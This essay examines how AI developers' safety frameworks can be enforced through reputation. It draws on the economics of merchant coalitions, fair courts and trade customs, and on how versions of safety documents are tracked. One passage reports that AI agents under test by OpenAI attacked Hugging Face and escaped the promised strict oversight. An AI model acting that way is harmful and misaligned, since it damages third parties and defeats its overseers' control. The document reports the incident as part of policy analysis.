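# Common conduct standards and the reputational enforcement of AI safety pledges

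## Background: safety pledges and punishment by reputation

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, many of them have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards as those abilities grow, and hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. Most of these promises began as voluntary, with no regulator to enforce them. A company that broke one mainly risked its reputation with its audience, meaning the customers, staff, investors, governments and journalists whose trust it needs.

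Loss of trust can be a serious penalty, but only if many people judge an act the same way. Such agreement is hard to reach when every company writes its own rules in its own terms.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers set out their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The research organisation METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found nine recurring parts. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the learned numbers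 that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to testing that draws out a model's full abilities.

Nine of the twelve also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The most common ones concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none, so nobody could accuse them of ignoring one. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where risk managers use explicit numerical limits.

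A threshold is the condition in an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if Y is not ready. Suppose a company called Larkfield has a rule for models that can coach a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. Larkfield will not release such a model until an outside team has spent a month trying, and failing, to get that coaching out of it. Larkfield tests each new model and releases those below the threshold as usual. A model at or above the threshold goes to the outside team. If the team gets the coaching out of it, Larkfield delays the release and repairs the safeguards.

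*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives a good reason to write safety pledges in if-then form. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same pledge, because it requires little until the capability appears. They only need to agree on what should happen if it does.

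They also need a way to tell when the capability has appeared, and the form is weaker here. The ideal test of Larkfield's threshold would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the virus, and compare them with novices who had no model. No one can run that experiment safely. The Carnegie primer lists substitutes, from laboratory work with a harmless stand-in to written questions about biology, and most tests in use when it appeared were cheap and simple. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably below the threshold, but one that passes could be above or below it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that a threshold is near.

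OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a real case. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and OpenAI significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions in response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Because OpenAI itself said Astra had reached this level, outsiders had little reason to dispute that the pledge's condition was met. There was more room to dispute whether OpenAI's response fulfilled the pledge, because its framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and two competent readers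 could disagree about whether the same protections were sufficient.

### Bilateral and multilateral reputation

Economists who study trade without reliable courts distinguish two ways in which a bad reputation can hurt a cheat. With bilateral reputation, only the cheated party reacts, usually by refusing further business. With multilateral reputational enforcement, many parties withdraw their trust or business from whoever broke the promise, including people whom the cheat never harmed. The Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who shunned an agent for cheating any one of them, are a famous example.

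The threat of losing customers deters Larkfield only if enough of them would leave. Suppose it would gain $50 million by skipping the month of outside testing, and each of its hundred large customers is worth $2 million in future profit. Losing one customer would not change its decision, but losing all hundred would cost it $200 million, more than it would gain. Now suppose all hundred hear about the skipped test and care, but only twenty read Larkfield's rule as forbidding it. If those twenty leave, Larkfield loses $40 million and still has a net gain of $10 million.

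Another reason safety pledges depend on multilateral reputation is that breaking one often leaves no obvious victim. A merchant whose goods never arrive knows that something is wrong. When a developer skips a safety test, it exposes the general public to risk, but most people will never hear of the test, and usually nothing bad will follow. The developer's own customers may even benefit, since they get the model a month sooner. Almost all of the punishment therefore has to come from bystanders, who have not been harmed themselves and can judge only from the wording of the promise and what is known about the developer's conduct.

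Bystanders will punish together under three conditions. They must learn what happened, agree that it was a breach, and have reason to act on that judgment. A breach is conduct that the promise, read as written at the time, did not permit.

None of these is easy to secure. Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, because the frameworks are new, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. Customers may also have little reason to act. One that is quite sure Larkfield broke its word may still stay because its own products run on Larkfield's model.

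The subject here is agreement that an act was a breach, which deserves separate treatment partly because it affects people's willingness to respond. An investor or a government office that expects everyone else to read the clause differently has less reason to act, since protesting alone harms the protester and has almost no effect on the developer. Bystanders need a conduct standard, a rule that says which acts are required or forbidden, clear enough that strangers would classify the same conduct the same way without consulting one another.

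### From the White House to state law

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on testing and security. Anthropic then published the industry's first safety framework, which the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates to September 19, 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. At the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. In 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a pledge to pause. In May OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European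 rules, and it also kept its Preparedness Framework.

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) cites a study which found that companies kept earlier voluntary pledges inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This pattern is compatible with a weak threat of punishment, but the pledges also differ in how hard they are to keep and how easily outsiders can check compliance.

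### Disagreements over facts, meaning and merit

Suppose Larkfield gives a new model to forty vetted research laboratories. It has not called in the outside team, because the model scored just under the threshold in Larkfield's own tests. A newspaper accuses Larkfield of breaking its rule, and people argue about it without addressing one another's points.

Some of them disagree about whether the model could coach a novice, which is a factual question that better tests would help answer. Others disagree about what the rule means. They may accept every fact and still differ on whether access for forty laboratories counts as a "release", or whether a biology student who has only attended lectures has "no laboratory training". Those questions can only be resolved by the rule's text, or a better text next time, and not by more testing. A third group disagrees about whether the rule is any good.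 Some of them think a month of testing is far too short, while others think the whole exercise is a waste of time. Their arguments may be excellent but have no bearing on whether Larkfield broke the rule it had.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it admitted that the policy's preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Meanwhile, the company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which left little basis for accusing it of breaking its policy. But it concedes that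 its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

Anthropic blames the immature science of testing for this, but that is probably only part of the explanation. The earlier threshold, as METR reproduces it, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Even if a perfect trial measured the help, somebody would still have to interpret the rule by deciding how much help is significant. The developer that makes this decision also has a stake in it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic justified the rewrite partly on the ground that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or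 even a pause.

People disagreed about what the pledge to pause meant. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as binding, but Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Had Anthropic released a model on those grounds in 2025, readers could have agreed on the facts and still disagreed about whether it had broken the pledge, depending on whether they relied on the main text or the footnote. I think most lawyers would have sided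 with those who relied on the footnote, but Anthropic had done little to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

Reactions to the rewrite itself were mostly about its merits. The new version turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and adds regular public risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that Anthropic was no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if someone else had released one first, and treated the change as a matter of trust. Williams and Freund also disliked the loss of the pledge at first, but warmed to the new version because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They add that some people now trust Anthropic's commitments less.

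A company's reputation can suffer even when it hasn't breached its policy. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revising them, and a developer that follows those provisions may weaken its policy without violating it. Critics can fairly call the new policy worse, but to call the revision a breach, they would have to point to words in the old policy that ruled it out.

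## Why merchant communities needed a shared definition of cheating

Merchants who relied on reputation to keep distant partners honest also needed rules to cite when they accused someone. Economists have explained why in some detail, and their favourite example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt who by the eleventh century were trading across the Muslim Mediterranean. Most of what historians know about them comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo where people left discarded papers that might contain the name of God. Many of those papers were business letters.

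### The distant agent's temptation

A trader in Old Cairo with cloth to sell in Palermo could send it to an agent there instead of making the long voyage himself. The agent might then report a lower price than he got and keep the difference. The economic historian Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the Maghribi traders controlled this temptation mostly through multilateral reputation, not courts. He defends this view against critics in *The Maghribi traders* (2012).

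Greif called the group a coalition. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reject his account but quote his rules for the coalition in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. Members hire only other members as agents, and they never hire an agent who has cheated a member. If an agent robs a known cheat who is later trading for himself, the other members do not consider it cheating.

A simplified version of Greif's model, with made-up numbers, shows why an agent would stay honest under these rules. Suppose he can steal 60 dinars in a year instead of earning his wage, and could make 10 dinars a year in other work. He values a dinar next year at 0.9 of a dinar now, so 10 dinars a year starting next year are worth 90 to him today. If stealing ends his career as an agent, it brings him 60 plus 90, or 150 dinars. An honest career at 15 dinars a year, starting this year, is also worth 150.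 A merchant must therefore pay him at least 15 dinars a year to keep him honest, which includes a wage premium of 5 dinars that he would lose by stealing.

Now suppose that only the robbed merchant reacts. Each year after his dismissal, the thief has an even chance of finding another merchant who will hire him on ordinary terms. Dismissal frightens him much less, so the wage needed to keep him honest rises to 37.5 dinars. Greif proved that, in general, this wage rises with the size of the temptation, with what the agent could earn elsewhere, and with a cheat's chances of finding new work. It falls when agents are more patient or when honest agents find new work more easily.

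Low wages benefit merchants as a group, but that does not explain why a merchant in Tunis would refuse to hire a capable agent who had robbed someone in Cairo. Greif explains the refusal by self-interest alone. Suppose one job in five ends each year for innocent reasons, such as the merchant's death. An honest agent finds another post at once, so 15 dinars a year still keeps him honest. A known thief who persuades one merchant to hire him will find no other post when that job ends. He therefore has less to lose by stealing again and must be paid 24 dinars a year to stay honest. The merchant in Tunis can get the same work from someone else for 15, so he has reason to turn the thief away even though the thief in this model is no more wicked than other agents.

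### One act, one interpretation

The merchant in Tunis shuns the thief because other merchants will shun him too. His reasoning therefore depends on all of them agreeing that the man cheated. Suppose an agent sells on credit, without asking, to a buyer who then goes bankrupt. If half the merchants consider that cheating and half consider it bad luck, the agent can still find work with the second half. A merchant who doesn't think he cheated is as useful to him as one who never heard about the sale, so the honest wage rises back towards 37.5 dinars. Even a merchant who disapproves has less reason to turn the agent away, because the agent's job prospects, and therefore the wage needed to keep him honest, are nearly normal.

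Written instructions alone could not settle such cases, because no trader could foresee every late ship or damp bale. Greif argued that customary rules of trade, which he called merchants' law, filled the gaps. These rules specified how an honest agent acted when his instructions did not cover a situation, and they gave everyone else a shared way to interpret what he had done. According to Greif, courts also publicised opportunism and helped define which actions counted as opportunism, though he thinks they did little to enforce agency agreements.

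The coalition's rule about robbing a cheat could not have worked without a shared definition of cheating. Under the rule, keeping a merchant's money was an offence unless he was a known cheat. Traders who disagreed about his standing would also have disagreed about whether the agent who kept his money was stealing from him or punishing him.

### How much agreement deterrence needs

As with Larkfield's hundred customers, the threat of lost trust works only if enough people see a breach. How many are enough depends partly on how often people misjudge honest conduct. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from a historian. A trader can gain 100 by cheating once. Other people's trust earns him 20 in every later period, and he discounts future earnings by a factor of 0.9 per period, so that trust is worth 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180 to him. The threat deters him only if he would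 lose at least 100 of that 180, or about 56%, by cheating.

Vague rules also hurt honest traders. Suppose some people mistake an honest trader's conduct for cheating and stop dealing with him, so that he loses 20% of his trust. Honesty now leaves him 144 instead of 180. Cheating gives him 100 plus the value of whatever trust remains, so he is deterred only if that remainder is worth no more than 44. Because honesty has become less rewarding, cheating must now lose him 76% of his trust instead of 56%.

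Suppose ten observers each hold a tenth of the trust placed in him. Under clear rules, six would have to leave to make cheating unprofitable. If honest conduct costs him 20%, eight would have to leave. If each observer judges independently and has a 70% chance of recognising the breach, there is an 85% chance that at least six will recognise it, but only a 38% chance that at least eight will. The chance of at least eight rises to 99% if each observer has a 95% chance of recognising the breach.

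These chances matter most when a partial boycott has no effect, perhaps because the remaining customers buy whatever the others leave. At a probability of 0.7, seven observers leave on average. If each departure adds to the trader's loss, he expects to lose 126, which deters him as long as honest conduct costs him nothing. If he loses nothing unless at least eight observers leave, and then loses everything, his expected loss falls to 69, and he cheats.

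Whether the observers judge independently also matters. Suppose all ten instead follow a single judge, who also recognises the breach only 70% of the time. They then leave together or not at all, so the expected loss returns to 126 even if a partial boycott achieves nothing. But they also share his mistakes, so an honest trader whom he condemns loses all ten at once.

### A judge who keeps the record

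*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) builds a model around a private judge. Its setting is the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants from distant places promised later deliveries and then went home. A buyer who received poor goods might win a judgment against the seller, but nobody could seize the seller's property once he had left.

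In one model of trade, each trader chooses between two moves in every deal, Honest and Cheat. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner loses more than the cheat earns. If everyone knows what everyone else did in their last deal, patient traders can stay honest even when they change partners constantly, because a cheat's next partner punishes him by cheating him back. Other traders must recognise that move as a punishment, because if they mistook it for a new offence, they would punish the trader who made it.

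In the model's next case, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows a partner's past. Every trader then cheats at every opportunity, because nothing he does today can affect how his next partner treats him.

The judge solves this problem without any power to coerce. Before a deal, each trader pays him to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record. If one trader then cheats the other, the victim can bring a complaint, at some expense, but only if he made his inquiry before the deal. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the judge records the refusal, and nobody who asks about him will deal with him honestly again.

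Damages must wipe out the profit from cheating and be worth more to the victim than a complaint costs. But if they are too large, the cheat will give up trading rather than pay, and a victim who expects that will not bother to complain. Within these limits the system is surprisingly robust. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, the inquiry costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half the value of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade still survives if traders value profit from the next deal at 90 percent or more of the same profit today.

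With a judge, bystanders do not have to decide whether a sack of wool in Champagne matched the seller's sample. They only have to know whether the seller's name is on a list. The judge does all the difficult interpretation, which the model leaves out because Milgrom and colleagues assume that he always identifies cheating correctly. They do consider a corrupt judge who threatens to blacken honest traders' names unless they pay him. They argue that the system can withstand some such threats because a judge loses valuable business if traders stop trusting him. But even an honest judge can face a contract that allows two readings.

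### A public classification that nobody has to love

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast 2011) starts from that kind of case. Its model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance. Suppose the price is 100, delivery costs the seller 55, and he values profit in the next period at 0.9 of profit today. Cheating one buyer saves him 55. If only that buyer stays away next time, he loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 to him today, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers stay away, he loses profits worth 81 today, which is more than he saved.

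The buyers, however, do not share a definition of cheating. Each judges the seller by what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of reasoning about what the deal required. A buyer who has reorganised his warehouse may start caring about packaging he never used to notice. Neither the other buyer nor the seller can predict this. A promise to boycott whenever either buyer feels wronged is therefore useless as a deterrent, because the seller cannot tell in advance which acts would provoke a boycott.

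They propose an institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not through public reasoning that everyone can follow, which they call a common logic. They suggest that a court, a merchants' guild, village elders or an archbishop could supply one. The institution needs no power to punish, because the buyers punish a cheating seller themselves by boycotting him. Each buyer has a selfish reason to join the boycott even when the seller cheated someone else. If a buyer keeps dealing with a condemned seller, everyone will conclude that he no longer thinks the common rules are worth defending. The threat of a joint boycott then loses all credibility, and the seller can cheat that buyer next.

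The common rules do not have to match anyone's private view closely. Suppose each buyer values the goods at 150, pays 100, and faces a 10% chance per period of what he would call cheating. Sitting out one period costs him 35 in expected profit. If he is sure that his boycott will restore deterrence, this reasoning implies that he will join as long as the common rules condemn at least about 26% of the acts he considers cheating. The rules must match his view more closely if he doubts that the other buyer will act. Critics with different opinions may therefore still be able to enforce one standard. A person who thinks a rule is far too lax may do better by punishing breaches of it than by holding out for a stricter rule that nobody else applies.

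People must also be able to predict from past decisions how the common logic will apply to a new case, and it must stay stable, since a buyer gives up profit now for protection later. It must be open to arguments from people with unusual needs. Its verdict must not depend on who is reasoning, and someone must make the final decision when the rules allow two answers.

Hadfield and Weingast prove only that such an order is possible in the case of two buyers who are both indispensable. They do not explain how traders would come to adopt a common logic, and they assume that everyone who consults it reaches the same verdict on any act. They expect a little ambiguity to do no harm but suspect that the limits are tight, and their argument suggests a reason. A buyer who keeps buying from an accused seller may have given up on the rules, or he may simply read them differently. If others cannot tell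 which, boycotts become harder to sustain.

### Did the Maghribi coalition exist?

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, the economists who quoted Greif's rules, re-examined the published Geniza letters and concluded that none of his examples showed a coalition at work. By their account, the Maghribis took disputes to Jewish courts first and often to Muslim ones as well. Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Many traders also had formal partnerships that set out each partner's investment, his share of profits and losses, and when accounts fell due. The published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. But this web had no clear membership and did not exclude outsiders, and Edwards and Ogilvie think it worked alongside the law much as it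 did among European merchants.

Greif replies that he never denied that merchants used courts, and that the issue is whether courts could keep an overseas agent honest once the agent had the goods. He says the secondary works his critics cite together contain only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in a Muslim court. He complains that one of the four appears under nine different references and thirteen times in sixteen footnotes.

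The two sides also disagree about Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was rumoured to have embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. Greif wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily then broke off relations with him. Edwards and Ogilvie put the reprimands only 315 miles away, and argue that Abūn's trouble began with an accusation in a court of law and that gossip merely added to it. Greif answers that they relied on a translation, and the original word for the court is *majlis*, which can mean any place where people gather. Abūn complained that people were ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him.

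Greif seems to have the stronger argument about this case. Traders who had lost nothing did shun Abūn, and 315 miles is far enough to show that the news had spread. But one well-documented scandal does not establish that there was a closed coalition with a fixed membership, or show how often merchants punished one another this way. The number of recorded lawsuits cannot establish the frequency either, because people put papers into the Geniza haphazardly and much of a trader's correspondence is missing.

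Abūn's case also shows the harm a false accusation can do. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom both sides cite, found that he cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network. If he was innocent, he lost a large part of his future trade anyway. An agent who sees that happen has less reason to value a clean record.

Separating debts from agency resolves part of the dispute. A debt has an amount and a date, so a court can check whether someone has paid it. A court would find it much harder to establish whether an agent in Palermo could have got a better price. Greif thinks the legal system handled some of the easily verified disputes and so reduced the number of costly boycotts. Reputational enforcement would then have been left with the cases in which people were most likely to disagree about what an honest agent should have done, which makes his merchants' law even more important.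 The partnerships Edwards and Ogilvie discuss suggest a more ordinary source of agreement, since traders wrote down some of the terms.

### The medieval law merchant

Later research has weakened the claims about merchants' law more than any other part of this account. Milgrom and colleagues wrote that by the end of the eleventh century a body of rules called the law merchant, or *lex mercatoria*, governed most commercial dealings in Europe and gave traders uniform standards in many places. If so, merchants in medieval Europe had themselves produced the shared definition of cheating that the theory requires.

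The legal scholar Stephen Sachs (2006), in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace*, calls this picture a modern distortion, which supporters of corporate self-regulation use to argue that global companies should write their own law. Sachs (2012) points out in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair* that merchants at medieval English fairs often went to court there. Those courts were local tribunals that heard all sorts of cases, using formal procedures and traditional methods of proof. Merchants had not set them up as private alternatives to the law.

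Emily Kadens, a legal historian, doubts that a uniform customary law could have existed or that merchants needed one. The most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, and customs seldom stayed the same when traders carried them between towns. Foreign merchants could trade without knowing the local custom because brokers and other intermediaries knew it for them. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens (2015) adds that local governments acted to protect traders' legal rights. Kadens (2004) had already argued that merchant customs operated within a framework of public force, without which they might not have regulated trade at all.

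Historians now almost unanimously reject the strong thesis that medieval merchants shared a universal customary law. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, says that archival research has so far turned up virtually no evidence of one. Medieval writers on the European continent did not use the phrase *lex mercatoria*. English writers did, but nearly always for special court procedures for merchants rather than rules about what a buyer owed a seller. A softer version of the thesis holds that merchant law was largely customary and essentially the same everywhere. Dyble objects that this confuses a long process, in which merchants' practices shaped legal rules, with a finished body of law that existed at a particular time.

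This weakens the history in Milgrom and colleagues' article more than it weakens their model, which requires only one judge whose verdicts the relevant traders can look up. The court of a single fair could have been that judge for the people who traded there, whatever rules it followed. Getting a merchant in another country to respect its verdicts would have been harder if he followed different customs.

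### Hay bales, cloth and lumber

Lisa Bernstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested the idea of shared custom on merchants who left much better records. Under American commercial law, courts are supposed to interpret contracts in light of unwritten trade customs, which assumes that such customs exist. Her 1999 research covered the hay, grain and feed, textile and silk trades in the early twentieth century. These merchants dealt with one another repeatedly over many years and in similar goods, so they should have been good at developing common customs. Each trade had private arbitration, and its associations decided to write the customs down so that arbitrators could apply them.

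Most of the trades took years to write down their customs, which would have been quick clerical work if everyone had known them. In *The Myth Of Trade Usages*, a talk that reviews her findings, Bernstein (2018) reports that hay dealers could not agree on what a bale was. A large bale in New York was not a large bale in the western states, and some dealers went by size while others went by weight. When somebody proposed "a reasonable time" as the deadline for a merchant to request certain freight charges, others ridiculed him. Their suggestions for a definite period included fifteen days and nine months. The word "reasonable" had let people with very different expectations believe that they agreed, as words like "significantly" can in an AI developer's capability threshold.

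New York's textile merchants disagreed about the meaning of "first quality" and "second quality" even though they had worked within three blocks of one another for over thirty years. They took eighteen years to produce a 39-page set of rules. The rules differed between branches of the trade, and some terms stayed undefined because nobody could agree on them. Merchants kept quarreling over key terms for another twenty years, including terms that the rules defined.

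Bernstein found similar difficulties in cotton and lumber. People disagreed about the actual size of a two-by-four, even though many knew it was not two inches by four, a fact that defenders of trade custom like to cite as common knowledge. Their answers varied between the West and the South, between wet and dry wood, and between the mill and the lumber yard. The trade associations eventually asked the federal government to decide, and it issued a product standard in 1964.

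Minutes of drafting meetings may exaggerate the confusion, since hay dealers did manage to trade with one another. People who gather to write rules spend their time on the points in dispute, and merchants also have an interest in definitions that favour their own goods, although Bernstein thinks self-interest is an unlikely explanation here. Her survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because nobody there was negotiating rules. Of those traders, 72% said there were unwritten practices they expected their partners to follow, but at first none could name an example. After further prompting, 65% offered one. Half of their answers were practices already in written industry rules, and most of the others were maxims such as "My word is my bond."

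Amarillo's traders did not even agree on the meaning of FOB ("free on board"), a standard abbreviation that determines who pays for shipping and bears the risk. About a third thought it stood for "fee on board", and 22% said "freight on board". Traders can use a term for years without discovering that they understand it differently, because the difference becomes apparent only when something goes wrong, which is also when an outsider has to judge whether someone broke a promise.

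Merchants cannot depend on a court to discover the custom. In Bernstein's study of American cases from 1970 to 2007, neither side ever produced statistics on how often merchants followed an alleged custom. In just over half of the trials in which a custom was found to exist, the only evidence for it was testimony from the parties or their employees. A court that relies on such witnesses may adopt one side's account of the custom.

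Bernstein says her evidence may be too limited to disprove that trade customs exist. But it casts doubt on the idea that merchants who deal with one another constantly will arrive at a common definition of bad performance just by trading. They seem to agree on broad principles, such as that hay should not smell bad, but differ on the details that lead to disputes.

### Rules, judges and appearances

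Multilateral reputational enforcement requires a conduct standard, but not a single unwritten code followed by all merchants, and few historians would now say that medieval merchants had one. Merchants got their standards from partnership contracts, town courts, association rule books and arbitrators. Custom alone seems to have worked for small groups and clear cases.

Some communities have managed with very little in writing. In 1992 Bernstein described the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose arbitrators decided cases largely by trade custom and common sense and gave no written reasons. If a member did not pay what he owed, the club posted his name for other dealers, who did not need to know how the arbitrators reached their decision. This works where people already trust the arbitrators and deal with one another face to face. Strangers have only the text to go on, so it needs to define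 cheating more fully. The textile merchants' twenty further years of disputes suggest that even a detailed text needs somebody to apply it, and AI pledges may need a standing interpreter for the same reason.

Shared rules also have drawbacks, and Greif names two. One is that customary rules change slowly. An agent who thinks of a better way to do business cannot simply adopt it, because other traders will take the change for cheating and nobody has the authority to announce a new custom. An association or a court can amend its rules, but it has reason to do so rarely. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer gives up a profitable purchase today because he expects the same rules to protect him later. If he thinks the rules will soon change, he may as well make the purchase.

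The other drawback is that agents begin to worry about how their actions look. Greif quotes a Maghribi agent who chose his course so that "it would not be said about me" that he had acted without orders. Suppose such an agent has been told to hold a cargo of pepper until spring, but he can see that the price is about to collapse. The owner would be better off if the agent sold at once. But traders in other ports would hear only that he had disobeyed, and his next job depends on them, so he keeps the pepper.

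## Finding which document binds a developer, and in which version

Anyone who accuses a developer of breaking a safety pledge has to quote the pledge. Finding the right text can be hard because a large developer may have several safety documents in force at once and may revise each of them more than once a year. Observers who quote different documents, or different versions of the same document, can agree on what the developer did and still disagree about whether it broke its pledge.

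### Listing and dating the documents

The first step is to list everything the developer has published about how it handles severe risks. The list should include its safety framework, any separate document it wrote to satisfy a law, any shared pledges it has signed, and the system card, or model card, for the model in question. The card reports on the model's tests and safeguards and usually comes out at launch.

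Public assurances belong on the list too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the attack, the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of misleading the public with assurances that such tests ran under strict control and constant oversight.

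Two documents by one developer can overlap but cover different scales of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The newer document would cover a cyberattack that killed two hundred people, but the older one addresses only larger harms.

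Anthropic also has two documents. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. A court applying SB 53 might look only at the compliance framework, but a customer deciding whether to trust Anthropic has no reason to ignore the voluntary policy. A sensible default is that a developer must comply with every document it has in force, unless one expressly replaces another.

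The next step is to find the version that applied on the day of the act. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, dates OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework to December 18, 2023. Version 2 dates from April 15, 2025. Third-party lists help confirm which version was current at a given time. When METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's was at 3.0. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 two months later.

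A change log is a good guide to what a developer altered, but it may be incomplete. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, OpenAI removed a provision from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 without listing the change. The safest method is to compare the old and new texts.

Automated trackers can help if the reader checks what they track. ConductAtlas (2026) detected a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page between September 2 and September 4, 2026. OpenAI had replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face attack with a link to the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3. The timing could look suspicious, but the change affected only the web page around the framework, as did a formatting change that ConductAtlas logged a week later.

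Models have versions too, and a dispute can depend on which one a developer tested. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had run further ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google spent that week answering questions about Deep Think with the published tests of an older model.

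### Promises, options and advice

Once a reader has the right version, they can sort its sentences by how far they commit the developer. OpenAI's two frameworks include examples of most levels of commitment. "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" is a promise, while "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" doesn't require OpenAI to consult anyone. Some promises include an exception, and the developer decides how broadly it applies. OpenAI, for instance, estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

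Many sentences are in the present tense, which makes them harder to classify. For example, OpenAI writes that it reviews the risk tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. This is worded as a description of a practice, but companies publish such descriptions so that outsiders will expect the practice to continue. Outsiders can reasonably treat the description as a promise unless the company has marked it as provisional.

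A developer's advice to others is separate from its own commitments. A developer that recommends a safeguard to the whole industry and then does not use it may look hypocritical, but it has not broken a promise, because it never promised to use the safeguard itself.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

OpenAI had both its Frontier Governance Framework and its older Preparedness Framework in force when it released Astra. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the model under the Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had done for GPT-5.6 in July.

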